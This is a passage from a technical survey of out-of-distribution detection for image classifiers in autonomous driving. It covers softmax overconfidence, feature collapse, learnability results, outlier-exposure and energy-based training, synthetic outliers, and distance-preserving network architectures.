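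Keeping inputs within the valid pixel range therefore does not prevent the effect, although a car is unlikely to encounter a scene of high-contrast noise. The same networks were overconfident on ordinary photographs. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was 0.80 on house numbers and 0.95 on new images of its own classes. Its AUROC for distinguishing the two was 0.85, and its FPR95 was 78%.

Pearce and colleagues object that multiplying an image by a large number is a poor model of unfamiliarity, because a digit with brighter pixels is still a digit. They argue that deep networks usually respond more weakly to unfamiliar images. Leaving out the bias, the logit for class k is

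zₖ = ‖wₖ‖ ‖h‖ cos θₖ

where θₖ is the angle between the features h and the class weights wₖ. The filters in a network respond most strongly to the patterns that training shaped them to find. An image without these patterns tends to give a shorter h, which narrows every gap between logits, or an unusual combination of features, which matches no class closely. Pearce and colleagues checked this with a network for digits shrunk to 9 by 9 black or white pixels. They ran more than 100 million random patterns through it, and the patterns with the highest confidence all had traits of digits.

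This experiment supports the objection for random patterns, which rarely contain anything like a digit. But a deer has legs, a body and an outline against the road, and these may well match the filters of a network that recognizes road users.

### Different objects with the same features

A network that turns 150,528 pixel values into 512 features must give many different images the same features. If it were a single linear layer, an image could be altered in at least 150,016 independent ways without changing any feature. Real networks are not linear, but they also discard most differences between images and keep mainly those that separate the known classes. Researchers call it feature collapse when a network gives unfamiliar inputs features that match those of familiar ones.

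If a network maps a deer and a cyclist to the same features, it also gives them the same logits and softmax confidence, so no threshold on either can separate them.

A network with a more cautious output layer can still be confidently wrong about unfamiliar inputs. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) considers networks whose last step is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that is confident only near its training examples. If the earlier layers are unconstrained, they may place the features of unfamiliar images close to those of familiar ones, and the Gaussian process will then be confident about both. A radial basis function layer would fail in the same way, because its guarantee concerns distances between features.

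Pearce and colleagues estimated how much each cause contributes. They trained ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, on each of five collections of small images and used the other four as unfamiliar data. A score computed from the softmax output had an average AUROC of 0.884, while a score based on how densely the training images fill each part of the feature space reached 0.926. They attributed the difference of 0.042 to failures of the softmax layer, and the remaining 0.074 between 0.926 and a perfect score of 1 to overlapping features.

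The second figure is probably too high, because any flaw in the density estimate counts as overlap. The balance also depends on the data. Overlap reduced performance by 0.5 points on handwritten digits and 17.5 on photographs in 100 classes. On images of clothing, the softmax layer reduced it by 9.7 points and overlap by only 1.5. Still, the experiment contradicts the common view that extrapolation to faraway inputs is the main problem. A designer who replaces only the output layer may leave most of the error.

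### The wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, extend the point into a general argument against detectors built on classifiers:

1. An OOD detector should determine whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data.
2. A detector built on a classifier has only the features and the logits to work with. The features can show whether the input is far from the training images in feature space. The logits can show whether the network is undecided between the known classes.
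3. Training rewards the classifier for separating the known classes from each other, and never for separating them from anything else.
4. An unfamiliar input can therefore have ordinary features and a confident label, while a familiar one can have unusual features or an ambiguous label.
5. In these cases the detector gives the wrong answer even if it measures distance or indecision perfectly, so a better formula for either will not repair it.

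The argument shows that such errors can occur, but not how often. A network may learn useful differences that its training did not reward, and Li and colleagues accept that training on large, varied datasets makes this more likely. So their claim that the whole approach is "fundamentally flawed" depends on how often the errors occur in practice.

For feature-based detectors, they mainly test the Mahalanobis score. Let h be the features of the input, μ_c the average features of class c, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much the features of familiar images vary around their class averages and how they vary together. The score is

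s(x) = −min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

A low score marks the input as unfamiliar. Dividing by the variation makes a small deviation count for more in directions where familiar images vary little. Suppose two unrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25. An input 2 units from the nearest class average scores −(2²/4) = −1 if the deviation is along the first feature and −(2²/0.25) = −16 if it is along the second.

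Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on only three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. When they then showed it dogs, the network's features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with its features for cats. The Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The task had not required the network to represent what distinguishes a dog from a cat. A smaller network, trained only on cars and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

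A network with only three classes is especially open to this criticism, since a network with more classes needs more features. Li and colleagues therefore also examined four networks trained on ImageNet-1k, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The unfamiliar images came from three collections: photographs of classes outside the 1,000, close-up textures, and plants and animals. For each pairing of network and collection, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learned from the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which gave it information no real detector has. On the harder collections, even the oracle could not clearly separate new familiar images from new unfamiliar ones.

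Li and colleagues go slightly too far in calling the oracle's remaining error irreducible. A linear classifier can only separate the two groups with a flat boundary, and a curved one might do better. But a deployed detector would have to find that curved boundary without seeing the unfamiliar images.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues found the main directions of variation in the features of familiar and unfamiliar images together, and kept the 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions that gave the Mahalanobis score its best AUROC. Using only these directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. The networks had thus learned some of the relevant differences, but irrelevant ones obscured them in the standard score. For one of the networks, the directions that worked best for photographs of new classes worsened the detection of textures and of plants and animals. A developer therefore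 can't select one set of directions and rely on it for every kind of unfamiliar input.

Detectors that use the logits also performed poorly. Across 14 networks and the three unfamiliar collections, softmax confidence had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, and three other scores computed from the logits also averaged more than 60%. All of these scores were about as good as chance on the "striped" textures. Such detectors can also mistake familiar images for unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects and so have several correct labels, which makes the network less confident in any one label. The AUROC for distinguishing these photographs from images of new classes was only about 0.6.

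That last result matters less for safety than for OOD detection. Dario and colleagues recommend judging alarms by whether the prediction was right, and by that test an alarm on a photograph with several plausible labels may be reasonable. Missing the dogs is still a failure, because a network without a class for dogs misclassifies every one. Li and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest for new kinds of objects, for which the network's prediction is always wrong. They also examined popular remedies, such as training on outliers, ensembles and larger models, and argue that none removes the underlying mismatch.

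### Learning from familiar examples alone

A different detector might not read a classifier at all. Learning theorists have asked whether any algorithm could learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples only. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend results from their 2022 conference paper *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*

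Let α now stand for the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector will meet. The risk of a detection rule r is

R(r) = (1 − α) R_in(r) + α R_out(r)

where R_in is the expected loss on familiar inputs and R_out the expected loss on unfamiliar ones. Detection is learnable if one algorithm, given more and more familiar examples, approaches the lowest risk that any available rule can achieve. It has to do so for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration, and at a rate that does not depend on the pair.

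Without restrictions on these pairs, this is impossible for any useful set of rules, because familiar and unfamiliar images can overlap. Suppose 10% of familiar images and 10% of unfamiliar ones look exactly alike. If unfamiliar images make up 1% of the traffic, accepting the look-alikes causes errors on 0.1% of all images and rejecting them causes errors on 9.9%. If unfamiliar images make up 90%, accepting the look-alikes causes errors on 9% and rejecting them causes errors on only 1%. The best rule depends on α, the share of unfamiliar images, and the training data contain no information about it.

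Detection can remain impossible even if no input could come from both distributions. Fang and colleagues prove this for sets of rules that can reject any given input, can accept infinitely many inputs, and have a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the rules can sort in every possible way. Most neural networks have a finite VC dimension, which normally guarantees that a task is learnable in ordinary supervised learning. Fang and colleagues prove similar results for AUROC, which does not depend on a chosen threshold, so the difficulty does not come from having to choose one.

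Fang and colleagues also show that detection is learnable under certain restrictions. It is learnable, for instance, if the number of possible inputs is finite and the set of rules is rich enough. A digital camera meets the first condition, since 150,528 pixel values with 256 levels each allow only finitely many images. But a rule that accepts only the images it has already seen would need a training set comparable in size to the number of possible familiar images. Another result covers a finite number of familiar distributions, which fits the practice of training on a few fixed collections. If the inputs are also bounded, detection is learnable exactly when, for each familiar distribution, a single rule can come as close as desired to the lowest loss both on that distribution and on every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany it. The researchers conclude that nobody should expect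 one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) distinguishes two senses in which OOD detection can be learned. Under uniform learnability, developers can calculate in advance how many examples they need for a given accuracy. Under non-uniform learnability, the algorithm eventually stops with a good rule, but the number of examples it needs depends on the unknown distribution.

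They show that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs does not guarantee even the weaker kind, whatever rules the algorithm may use. In their example, familiar inputs can lie anywhere on a line from 0 to 1 except at a single point, where all unfamiliar inputs lie. No amount of familiar data reveals where that point is, because any finite sample leaves infinitely many candidates. The set of rules of the form "accept everything but this point" has a VC dimension of only 1, so the example also disproves Fang and colleagues' conjecture that such a simple set would suffice.

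For any learning rule, there are non-overlapping distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs for which the expected risk is at least α(1 − α), where α is the fraction of inputs that are unfamiliar. If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, this lower bound is 9%. A detector that never raises an alarm has a risk of 10%, so in the worst case learning lowers the risk by at most one percentage point.

Garov and Chaudhuri then add assumptions until detection becomes possible:

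| Assumption | Does an algorithm eventually succeed? | Can developers fix the sample size in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap | Not in general | Not in general |
| A known minimum distance separates them | Yes | Yes, if the familiar data also fit within a known size |
| No overlap, and the density of one of the two changes smoothly, within known limits | Yes | Yes, if the familiar data also fit within a known size |
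| No overlap, and the familiar region is convex | Not in general, with two or more dimensions | Not in general |
| As in the row above, and the familiar data have a density | Yes | Not in general, even within a known size |

The algorithm for the second row accepts any input within a distance τ of a training example, which is safe if every unfamiliar input is more than τ from every familiar one. With enough examples, the balls of radius τ around them cover nearly all the familiar data, but the number needed can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. If covering the data took two balls along each dimension, 20 dimensions would need about a million balls and 512 dimensions about 10¹⁵⁴. Real images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, which makes the task easier, but nobody knows how much easier for images of a city street.

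The assumptions also have to hold in the space where the detector measures distance. Images of a deer and a cyclist differ in thousands of pixels, so there is a gap between them, but feature collapse can close that gap in feature space. In the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, the features of dogs overlap with those of cats, so the minimum distance is zero and the guarantee does not apply. Designers can therefore aim to structure and train the network so that it preserves the gap in feature space.

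Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing detectors may do better than the theory predicts because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties. The theorems concern the worst pair in a large collection, and conditions on a road may be far from that worst case. Even so, developers can test a minimum distance only against unfamiliar objects they already have.

### Whether partial detection reduces harm

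One reply to these results is that a detector doesn't have to be perfect, since a car that notices some unfamiliar objects seems safer than one that notices none. Pearce and colleagues report that plain softmax confidence reaches an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.99 on common benchmarks.

The detector's effect on safety depends on its false alarms. Li and colleagues measured an average FPR95 of 66.5% for softmax confidence, which means that a threshold accepting 95% of familiar objects also accepts 66.5% of unfamiliar ones. If one object in 1,000 is unfamiliar, then among 100,000 objects the detector catches about 34 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and raises about 5,000 false alarms, so about one alarm in 150 is real. If the car responds by slowing slightly, 149 needless responses may be acceptable to detect one unfamiliar object, such as a deer. If it brakes hard each time, the false alarms may cause more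 collisions than the detector prevents.

The benefit also depends on which unfamiliar objects the detector misses. The experiments suggest that its 34% average combines kinds of object it nearly always catches with kinds it almost never does. The dogs as a group shared the features of cats, and the striped textures as a group went undetected. If the detector instead caught any given deer about a third of the time, several looks at the same deer might help. But a car that meets a kind of object its detector almost never catches will probably miss it in frame after frame, and so will every other car with the same network.

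Partial detection can reduce harm if the response to an alarm is mild enough. But Pearce and colleagues tested their detectors on unrelated image collections, and warn that softmax confidence may be less effective on other kinds of unfamiliar data. A detector that catches 90% of the unfamiliar objects in a test set may remove much less than 90% of the danger on the road, because most of that danger may come from unfamiliar objects whose features match those of familiar ones.

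## Training on outliers and changing the loss

Ordinary training never rewards a classifier for separating its known classes from everything else, so an obvious remedy is to add such a reward. Du (2025), in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis, writes the new training objective as a sum of two risks:

minimise R_accuracy + λ R_reliability

R_accuracy is the usual expected loss on familiar images. R_reliability is the expected loss from failing to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. The weight λ sets how much accuracy the developers will give up to make the model better at telling them apart. When λ is zero, the formula reduces to ordinary training.

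Developers can estimate R_accuracy from their training set. Estimating R_reliability also requires examples of unfamiliar inputs, and the problem would largely be solved if developers had a representative set of them. The methods differ mainly in what they use in place of that set.

### Outlier exposure

The simplest substitute is a large set of pictures from somewhere else. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, train a classifier to label familiar images correctly and to spread its probability evenly over all K classes when it receives an outlier, meaning any image from the other set. The loss is

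L = mean over familiar images of (−log p_y) + λ · mean over outliers of (−(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ)

where p_y is the probability of the correct class. The second term is smallest when every class has probability 1/K. Suppose the network for cars, pedestrians and cyclists gives a deer the probabilities 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The second term is then 2.40. With three equal probabilities it would be 1.10, the lowest possible value. Training on this image therefore pushes the confidence in "car" down towards 0.33.

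For the main image experiments, Hendrycks and his co-authors took networks already trained in the usual way and trained them with the new loss for ten more passes through the data, with λ at 0.5. The outliers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a set of small pictures scraped from the web, after removing any that also appear in the CIFAR collections. The test outliers came from other sources, including textures, house numbers, scenes and artificial noise. The average AUROC of softmax confidence rose from 0.893 to 0.978 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.731 to 0.879 for CIFAR-100. For a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, it rose from 0.665 to 0.906 after training with outliers from about 22,000 classes.

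These are large gains, but they leave many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar images, the CIFAR-10 network flagged 34.9% of familiar images before outlier exposure and 9.5% afterwards. If one object in 1,000 is unfamiliar, a 9.5% rate still means about 100 false alarms for every correct detection. The CIFAR-100 network still flagged 38.5% of familiar images after outlier exposure.

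Outlier exposure can also help detectors that are not classifiers. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a model on CIFAR-10 to estimate how probable an image is, and found that it assigned higher probabilities to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Its AUROC for detecting the house numbers was 0.158, far worse than guessing. Training with a ranking loss on outliers raised the AUROC to 0.758.

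### The energy score

A network trained this way still expresses unfamiliarity through its softmax confidence, which ignores the overall level of the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, propose a score that keeps the level:

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Low energy marks an input as familiar. In a two-class problem, an image with logits (10, 0) and one with logits (2, −8) both have a softmax confidence of 0.99995, because the gap between the logits is 10 in each case. The sum of exponentials is about 22,027 for the first and 7.39 for the second, which gives energies of about −10 and −2. In the three-class example, the car with logits 5, 2 and 1 and the deer with logits 1, −2 and −3 both have a confidence of 0.94, but the car's energy is −5.07 and the deer's is −1.07.

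The two scores are related by

log(softmax confidence) = z_max + E(x)

where z_max is the largest logit. A familiar image tends to have a high z_max and a low energy, and adding them cancels much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images. For one CIFAR-10 photograph and one picture of a house number, Liu and his co-authors report confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

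Liu and colleagues interpret low energy as a sign that the training data are dense around the input. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. Cross-entropy depends only on the differences between logits, so a network could shift all of an image's logits by any amount, and by a different amount for each image, which would change the energies without changing the loss. They argue that training still tends to lower the energy of familiar images, because it raises the correct logit, which usually dominates the sum. But nothing in the usual loss raises the energy of unfamiliar images.

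Their second proposal adds that pressure. Developers choose two limits, m_in for familiar images and a higher one, m_out, for outliers, and add this term to the cross-entropy loss:

λ · [mean over familiar images of max(0, E(x) − m_in)² + mean over outliers of max(0, m_out − E(x))²]

Suppose m_in is −8 and m_out is −3. A familiar image with energy −10 adds no penalty, and one with energy −6 adds 4 before weighting. An outlier with energy −7 adds 16, and training pushes its energy up until it reaches −3.

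Unlike outlier exposure, this term does not require equal class probabilities. The image with logits (2, −8) has an energy of −2, so as an outlier it satisfies the limit even though the network still labels it with a confidence of 0.99995. The training would not help a planner that receives only the label and its softmax confidence, so the developers have to pass on the energy as well.

Liu and colleagues compared both uses of the energy score with older methods, using one network architecture and the average over six collections of unfamiliar images. The figures are FPR95:

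| Method | Outliers in training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | No | 51.0% | 80.4% |
| Energy score | No | 33.0% | 73.6% |
| Mahalanobis score | No | 37.1% | 54.0% |
| Outlier exposure | Yes | 8.5% | 58.1% |
| Energy-margin training | Yes | 3.3% | 47.6% |

Energy-margin training barely changed the error rate on the known classes. With 100 classes, the best method still accepted almost half of the unfamiliar images, although the results for CIFAR-10 look close to a solution. Outlier exposure did slightly worse with 100 classes than the Mahalanobis score, which used no outliers in training.

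The plain energy score has not kept its advantage over softmax confidence on larger images. It was among the logit scores that did poorly in the ImageNet tests by Li and colleagues. With a ResNet-50, it accepted more than three quarters of the images from new classes, slightly more than softmax confidence did. It did better on close-up textures, accepting just under 60%, compared with 66% for softmax confidence. Keeping the level of the logits helps only if unfamiliar images produce lower logits, and photographs of new kinds of object often don't.

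### Synthetic outliers

Collecting outliers takes work because someone must check that none of them shows a known class. This is especially difficult for road scenes, because almost any street photograph contains a car. Du et al. therefore developed Virtual Outlier Synthesis (VOS), first published in 2022, which creates outliers from the network's own features.

VOS was designed for object detectors as well as classifiers. During training it keeps the features of recent examples of each class, computes their average and a covariance matrix shared by all classes, and treats each class as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud in feature space. It draws 10,000 random points from each cloud and keeps the least likely one as a virtual outlier. The last layer converts this point into logits, from which VOS computes an energy. A small additional network φ, trained along with the detector, turns the energy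 into a score, and the extra loss is

L_uncertainty = mean over virtual outliers v of [−log σ(φ(E(v)))] + mean over familiar objects x of [−log σ(−φ(E(x)))]

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). The loss is low when φ is high for virtual outliers and low for familiar objects. When the detector is in use, the same φ supplies the alarm.

The virtual outliers lie close to the familiar classes. In a cloud of points with 512 independent features, each scaled to a variance of 1, a typical point is about 22.6 units from the centre, and the least likely of 10,000 points is about 25.3 units away, or 12% farther. Du puts the outliers there so that the network learns a tight boundary around each class. But a virtual outlier is a list of features without any pixels, so it can't train the earlier layers to detect antlers. If those layers give a deer the same features as a cyclist, a tighter boundary around "cyclist"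 will still enclose the deer.

Du trained a standard object detector on BDD-100k, a collection of road scenes with ten labelled classes, and tested it on unfamiliar objects from a set of everyday photographs. At the usual threshold, the detector accepted 60.1% of the unfamiliar objects with the plain energy score and still accepted 44.3% with VOS. VOS also raised AUROC from 0.775 to 0.869 and left performance on the known classes unchanged. With CSI, an earlier training method, the detector accepted 47.1% of the unfamiliar objects and performed slightly worse on the known classes.

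A second experiment, on everyday photographs with 20 known classes, compared different kinds of outlier:

| Outliers used in training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None (plain energy score) | 0.837 |
| Familiar features with random noise added | 0.680 |
| Images from a generative network | 0.837 |
| Pure random noise in feature space | 0.860 |
| VOS | 0.887 |
| Real photographs (outlier exposure) | 0.902 |

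Using real photographs as outliers worked slightly better than VOS, and using pure noise gave almost half the improvement that VOS did. The gap between real and synthetic outliers is much wider on CIFAR-10, where VOS had an FPR95 of 24.9%. Liu and colleagues reported 3.3% with real outliers on the same architecture and test collections.

Two later methods from the same group make outliers differently. NPOS drops the assumption that each class forms a Gaussian cloud. It finds training examples far from their neighbours and samples points around them. Dream-OOD makes outlier images with Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from text. It first trains an image network so that the features of each class line up with Stable Diffusion's text representation of the class name. It then samples features near the edge of a class and has Stable Diffusion generate images from them. People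 can inspect these images, which also pass through every layer of the classifier, unlike the virtual outliers from VOS.

Du tested all three on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Dream-OOD generated 100,000 images for training and reached an average FPR95 of 38.8%, compared with 44.0% for NPOS and 49.0% for VOS. The plain energy score reached 48.7%, so VOS gave no improvement on this measure. ReAct, a post-hoc detector that needs no retraining, reached 41.2%. Dream-OOD's lead of 2.4 points over ReAct looks small given the extra image generation and training.

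The averages also hide large differences between kinds of image. On textures, NPOS accepted 9.0% of the unfamiliar images and Dream-OOD accepted 54.0%. On photographs of places, NPOS accepted 59.7% and Dream-OOD 39.9%. All these figures are Du's own. A developer who tested only one kind of image could easily have picked the worse method for the other.

### A class for unknown things

Developers can add an "unknown" output to the network and label every outlier with it, rather than training the network to give outliers even probabilities or high energy. The network for road users would then have four logits, and a deer could in principle get a high score for the correct answer, "unknown". Li and colleagues call this the most natural way to correct the mismatch between classification and OOD detection.

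Adding a class for unknown objects has mostly done worse than the alternatives in direct comparisons. Hendrycks and colleagues found that outlier exposure improved classifiers with a reject class, but these remained less competitive than ordinary classifiers trained to give outliers even probabilities. When Du labelled the virtual outliers from VOS as an additional class, FPR95 on the everyday photographs rose from 47.5% to 65.3%, and the detector also became worse at finding known objects. On the road scenes, FPR95 rose from 44.3% to 53.0%. Du attributes this to the harder classification task. Another difficulty is that members of a known class share features a network can learn, such as wheels or legs, while "unknown" includes everything from deer to smoke.

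In an experiment by Li and colleagues, a network seems to have learned to detect images that resembled its outlier examples, rather than any image outside its known classes. They trained a ResNet-18 on two classes from CIFAR-100, keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unknown class, and tested it on the remaining CIFAR-100 classes. The network recognised bottles and cans as unknown, since both resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

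The experiment is very small, with only two known classes and two unknown ones, and a larger set of unknowns would presumably cover more. But the errors follow a pattern that matters on the road. An unfamiliar object that looks more like a known class than like any of the training outliers will probably get the known label, and a car is most likely to treat such objects wrongly with confidence.

### Losses that need no outliers

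Developers can also change the loss while training only on familiar images. Logit normalisation replaces the logits z in the training loss with z/(τ‖z‖), where ‖z‖ is the Euclidean norm of z and τ is a constant. The logits (5, 2, 1) and (50, 20, 10) then give the same loss, so the network can't reduce the loss by scaling up all the logits, only by changing the proportions between them.

The constant τ limits how confident the network can become during training. With three classes and τ = 1, the highest possible confidence is 0.63, reached when the logits are in the proportion 2, −1, −1. Lowering τ to 0.25 raises the maximum to 0.985. If τ is too large, the loss keeps penalising the network on images it already classifies perfectly, and if τ is too small, the limit has no practical effect.

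Logit normalisation removes one cause of overconfidence, but it doesn't prevent feature collapse. The normalised loss also doesn't depend on the length of the logit vector, so there is no obvious way to combine the method with the energy score, which relies on the level of the raw logits.

In evidential learning, the network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence eₖ for each class k, rather than a probability. With αₖ = eₖ + 1 and S = Σₖ αₖ, the probability of class k is αₖ/S and the uncertainty is u = K/S, where K is the number of classes. The αₖ define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how likely each possible set of class probabilities is and narrows as S grows.

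| Evidence for car, pedestrian, cyclist | Class probabilities | Uncertainty u |
|---|---|---|
| 27, 0, 0 | 0.93, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.1 |
| 9, 9, 9 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.1 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.0 |

The last two rows show why the method is appealing. Softmax would give a blurred road user and a deer the same three equal probabilities, but an evidential network can, in principle, output plenty of conflicting evidence for the blurred road user and none for the deer.

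The published criticism is that u does not measure lack of knowledge. A common form of the loss is the expected squared error under the Dirichlet distribution, which for one image is

Σₖ [(yₖ − pₖ)² + pₖ(1 − pₖ)/(S + 1)]

where pₖ = αₖ/S, and yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. For any fixed probabilities, the second part shrinks as S grows, so the loss always favours more evidence. This is true whether the training set contains a hundred cyclists or a million. What stops the evidence from growing is an added penalty, usually on evidence for the wrong classes, or simply the end of training. The size of u therefore depends on settings the developers chose, whereas epistemic uncertainty should depend on how much relevant data the network has seen.

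The loss also has no term for unfamiliar images. If an evidential network outputs no evidence when shown a deer, that is because its function happens to extend that way beyond the training data. Feature collapse can make it fail, as it can with softmax. The value u may still rank some unfamiliar images correctly, but a developer should treat it as another score to test, not present it in a safety argument as a measurement of ignorance.

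### Whether the training transfers to other outliers

The objection to all training on outliers is that it only extends the list of known hazards. For example, once developers include deer in the outlier set, a deer is a known unknown. The objection is correct about every image in the set, so the method helps with unknown unknowns only if the network also flags things the set does not contain.

Training on some outliers barely helps a classifier detect other kinds. When Hendrycks and colleagues used distorted copies of familiar images, the classifier memorised the distortion and detected new kinds of image no better than before. Images from a generative network raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 only from 0.881 to 0.896, compared with 0.972 for real pictures from the web. A CIFAR-100 classifier trained with CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers hardly improved, although the photographs were real and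 numerous.

Variety seems to matter more than quantity. Hendrycks and colleagues exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to outliers from 10, 30 and 50 classes of CIFAR-100. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how many outliers the detector finds and how many of its alarms are correct. The area was 78.5% with 10 classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50, and using more than 50 barely helped. It reached 90.5% with the far more varied pictures from the web, and 50,000 of those pictures worked nearly as well as the larger sample.

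The benefit can also extend to outliers quite unlike those used in training. Training a house-number classifier with natural photographs as outliers raised its AUROC for detecting icons such as emojis from 0.964 to 0.998. House numbers are an unusually narrow class of image, though, and a network that has to recognise everything on a street has far more things it could confuse.

Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR pictures from their outliers, but a scrape of 80 million web images probably contains scenes and textures much like those in the test. Their main results therefore show that the training transfers to new images, but are weaker evidence that it transfers to new kinds of thing. Li and colleagues used a different set of outliers, called TIN-597, with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Detection improved on most of the six test collections but not on handwritten digits, which look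 very unlike natural photographs.

Generating strange versions of known classes may be a better way to broaden the outlier set than listing more object names. As a comparison for Dream-OOD, Du used Stable Diffusion to generate outliers from the names of the 900 ImageNet classes that the classifier had not been trained to recognize. Training on these gave an FPR95 of 43.6%, against 38.8% (lower is better) with the same number of pictures sampled near the edges of the known classes.

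On this evidence, training on a broad set of outliers also helps with similar outliers, without developers having to think of each one. The objection is therefore too strong if it means that the training helps only with the outliers in the set. But we can't predict from this evidence how far beyond the training set the benefit extends.

Du also discusses taking outliers from the place where the model runs. A fleet of cars records unlabelled images, most of them familiar, so their distribution is

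P_wild = (1 − π) P_in + π P_out

where π is the unknown share of unfamiliar images. A method called SAL first picks out likely outliers from this mixture and then trains a detector on them. This at least draws the outliers from real roads. If π is 0.001, however, a million recorded objects contain only 1,000 unfamiliar ones, and the selection step has to find them without labels. It also can't help the first car that meets a new kind of object, since the object enters the training set only after some car has driven past it.

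### The cost in fog

Training a network to be unsure about a large set of images can also make it unsure about images it should recognize. Li and colleagues compared a ResNet-18 trained with outlier exposure to an ordinarily trained one on image collections showing the known classes under changed conditions. Two of the collections contained photographs from other sources, and a third contained CIFAR-10 images altered by 15 kinds of corruption, including fog, snow, frost and motion blur. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy on these images by more than 10%, and it also significantly reduced accuracy on unchanged CIFAR-10 images.

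The earlier papers reported almost no drop in accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues chose λ to keep the drop negligible. They and Liu's group also mostly added outliers only in a short final stage of training, whereas Li and colleagues used them for all 100 passes through the data. This may explain why the results on unchanged images differed. But the earlier experiments measured accuracy only on ordinary test images of the known classes, so they could not have detected a drop on foggy images.

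For a car, this drawback could outweigh the benefit. The network should still recognise a pedestrian in fog and raise an alarm for a deer in clear weather. Both pictures look unlike its training set, and outlier exposure trains it to lower its confidence on such pictures. Developers can add labelled images of pedestrians in conditions such as fog to the familiar set, so that the accuracy term counteracts the outlier term, but only for conditions they have thought of. They should at least measure accuracy in fog, rain and darkness before and after adding outliers, along with AUROC.

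## Network structures that keep unfamiliar inputs far from familiar ones

Developers can also constrain the network itself, without changing the training images. The aim is for an object unlike anything in the training set to get features far from those of every training image, and for confidence to fall as that distance grows. This approach needs no outliers, so it does not depend on which ones the developers thought of or collected.

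Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, derive this aim from a worst-case argument. A model learns the correct labels only for inputs like its training data, and elsewhere the true labels could be anything. Suppose developers want the lowest expected loss under the least favourable labels, and measure loss by the squared error of the class probabilities. The best prediction is then

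p(k | x) = P_in(x) · p_train(k | x) + (1 − P_in(x)) · 1/K

where P_in(x) is the probability that x is familiar, p_train is the trained network's own prediction and K is the number of classes. If the three-class network gives the deer 0.94 for "car", and there is a 10% chance that the image is familiar, the best confidence is 0.1 × 0.94 + 0.9 × 1/3, or 0.39.

The formula is useful only if we can estimate P_in(x), and softmax confidence is a poor estimate. Liu, Lin and colleagues argue that the network must measure how far an input lies from the training data. To do this, they say, its hidden layers must preserve distances between inputs, and its output layer must respond to distances between features.

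### The two-sided Lipschitz condition

Let h(x) be the features of input x, and d(x, x′) the distance between two inputs. The hidden layers preserve distance if there are constants L₁ and L₂, with 0 < L₁ < 1 < L₂, such that for every pair of inputs

L₁ · d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · d(x, x′)

Mathematicians call this a two-sided Lipschitz, or bi-Lipschitz, condition. The left side rules out feature collapse, because two different inputs can't have the same features. The right side keeps the features smooth. Without it, a little sensor noise could move the features of an ordinary car far from those of other cars, and the network would generalise badly. The right side isn't enough alone, because a network that gives every image the same features would satisfy it.

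Residual connections offer a way to secure both. A residual block adds its input to the result of its own computation, so its output is x + g(x). Suppose g changes by at most α times as much as its input does, with α below 1. Two inputs at distance 1 are then still at least 1 − α apart after the block, because g can cancel only part of the difference, and at most 1 + α apart. For n such blocks in a row,

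L₁ = (1 − α)ⁿ and L₂ = (1 + α)ⁿ

Spectral normalisation keeps α small. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen any vector. After each training step, the program estimates this norm. If the estimate λ exceeds a chosen limit c, the program multiplies all the weights by c/λ. For example, if the norm is 2 and the limit is 0.5, the program reduces each weight to a quarter of its value. ReLU units never increase distances, so a block with one such matrix has an α of at most 0.5.

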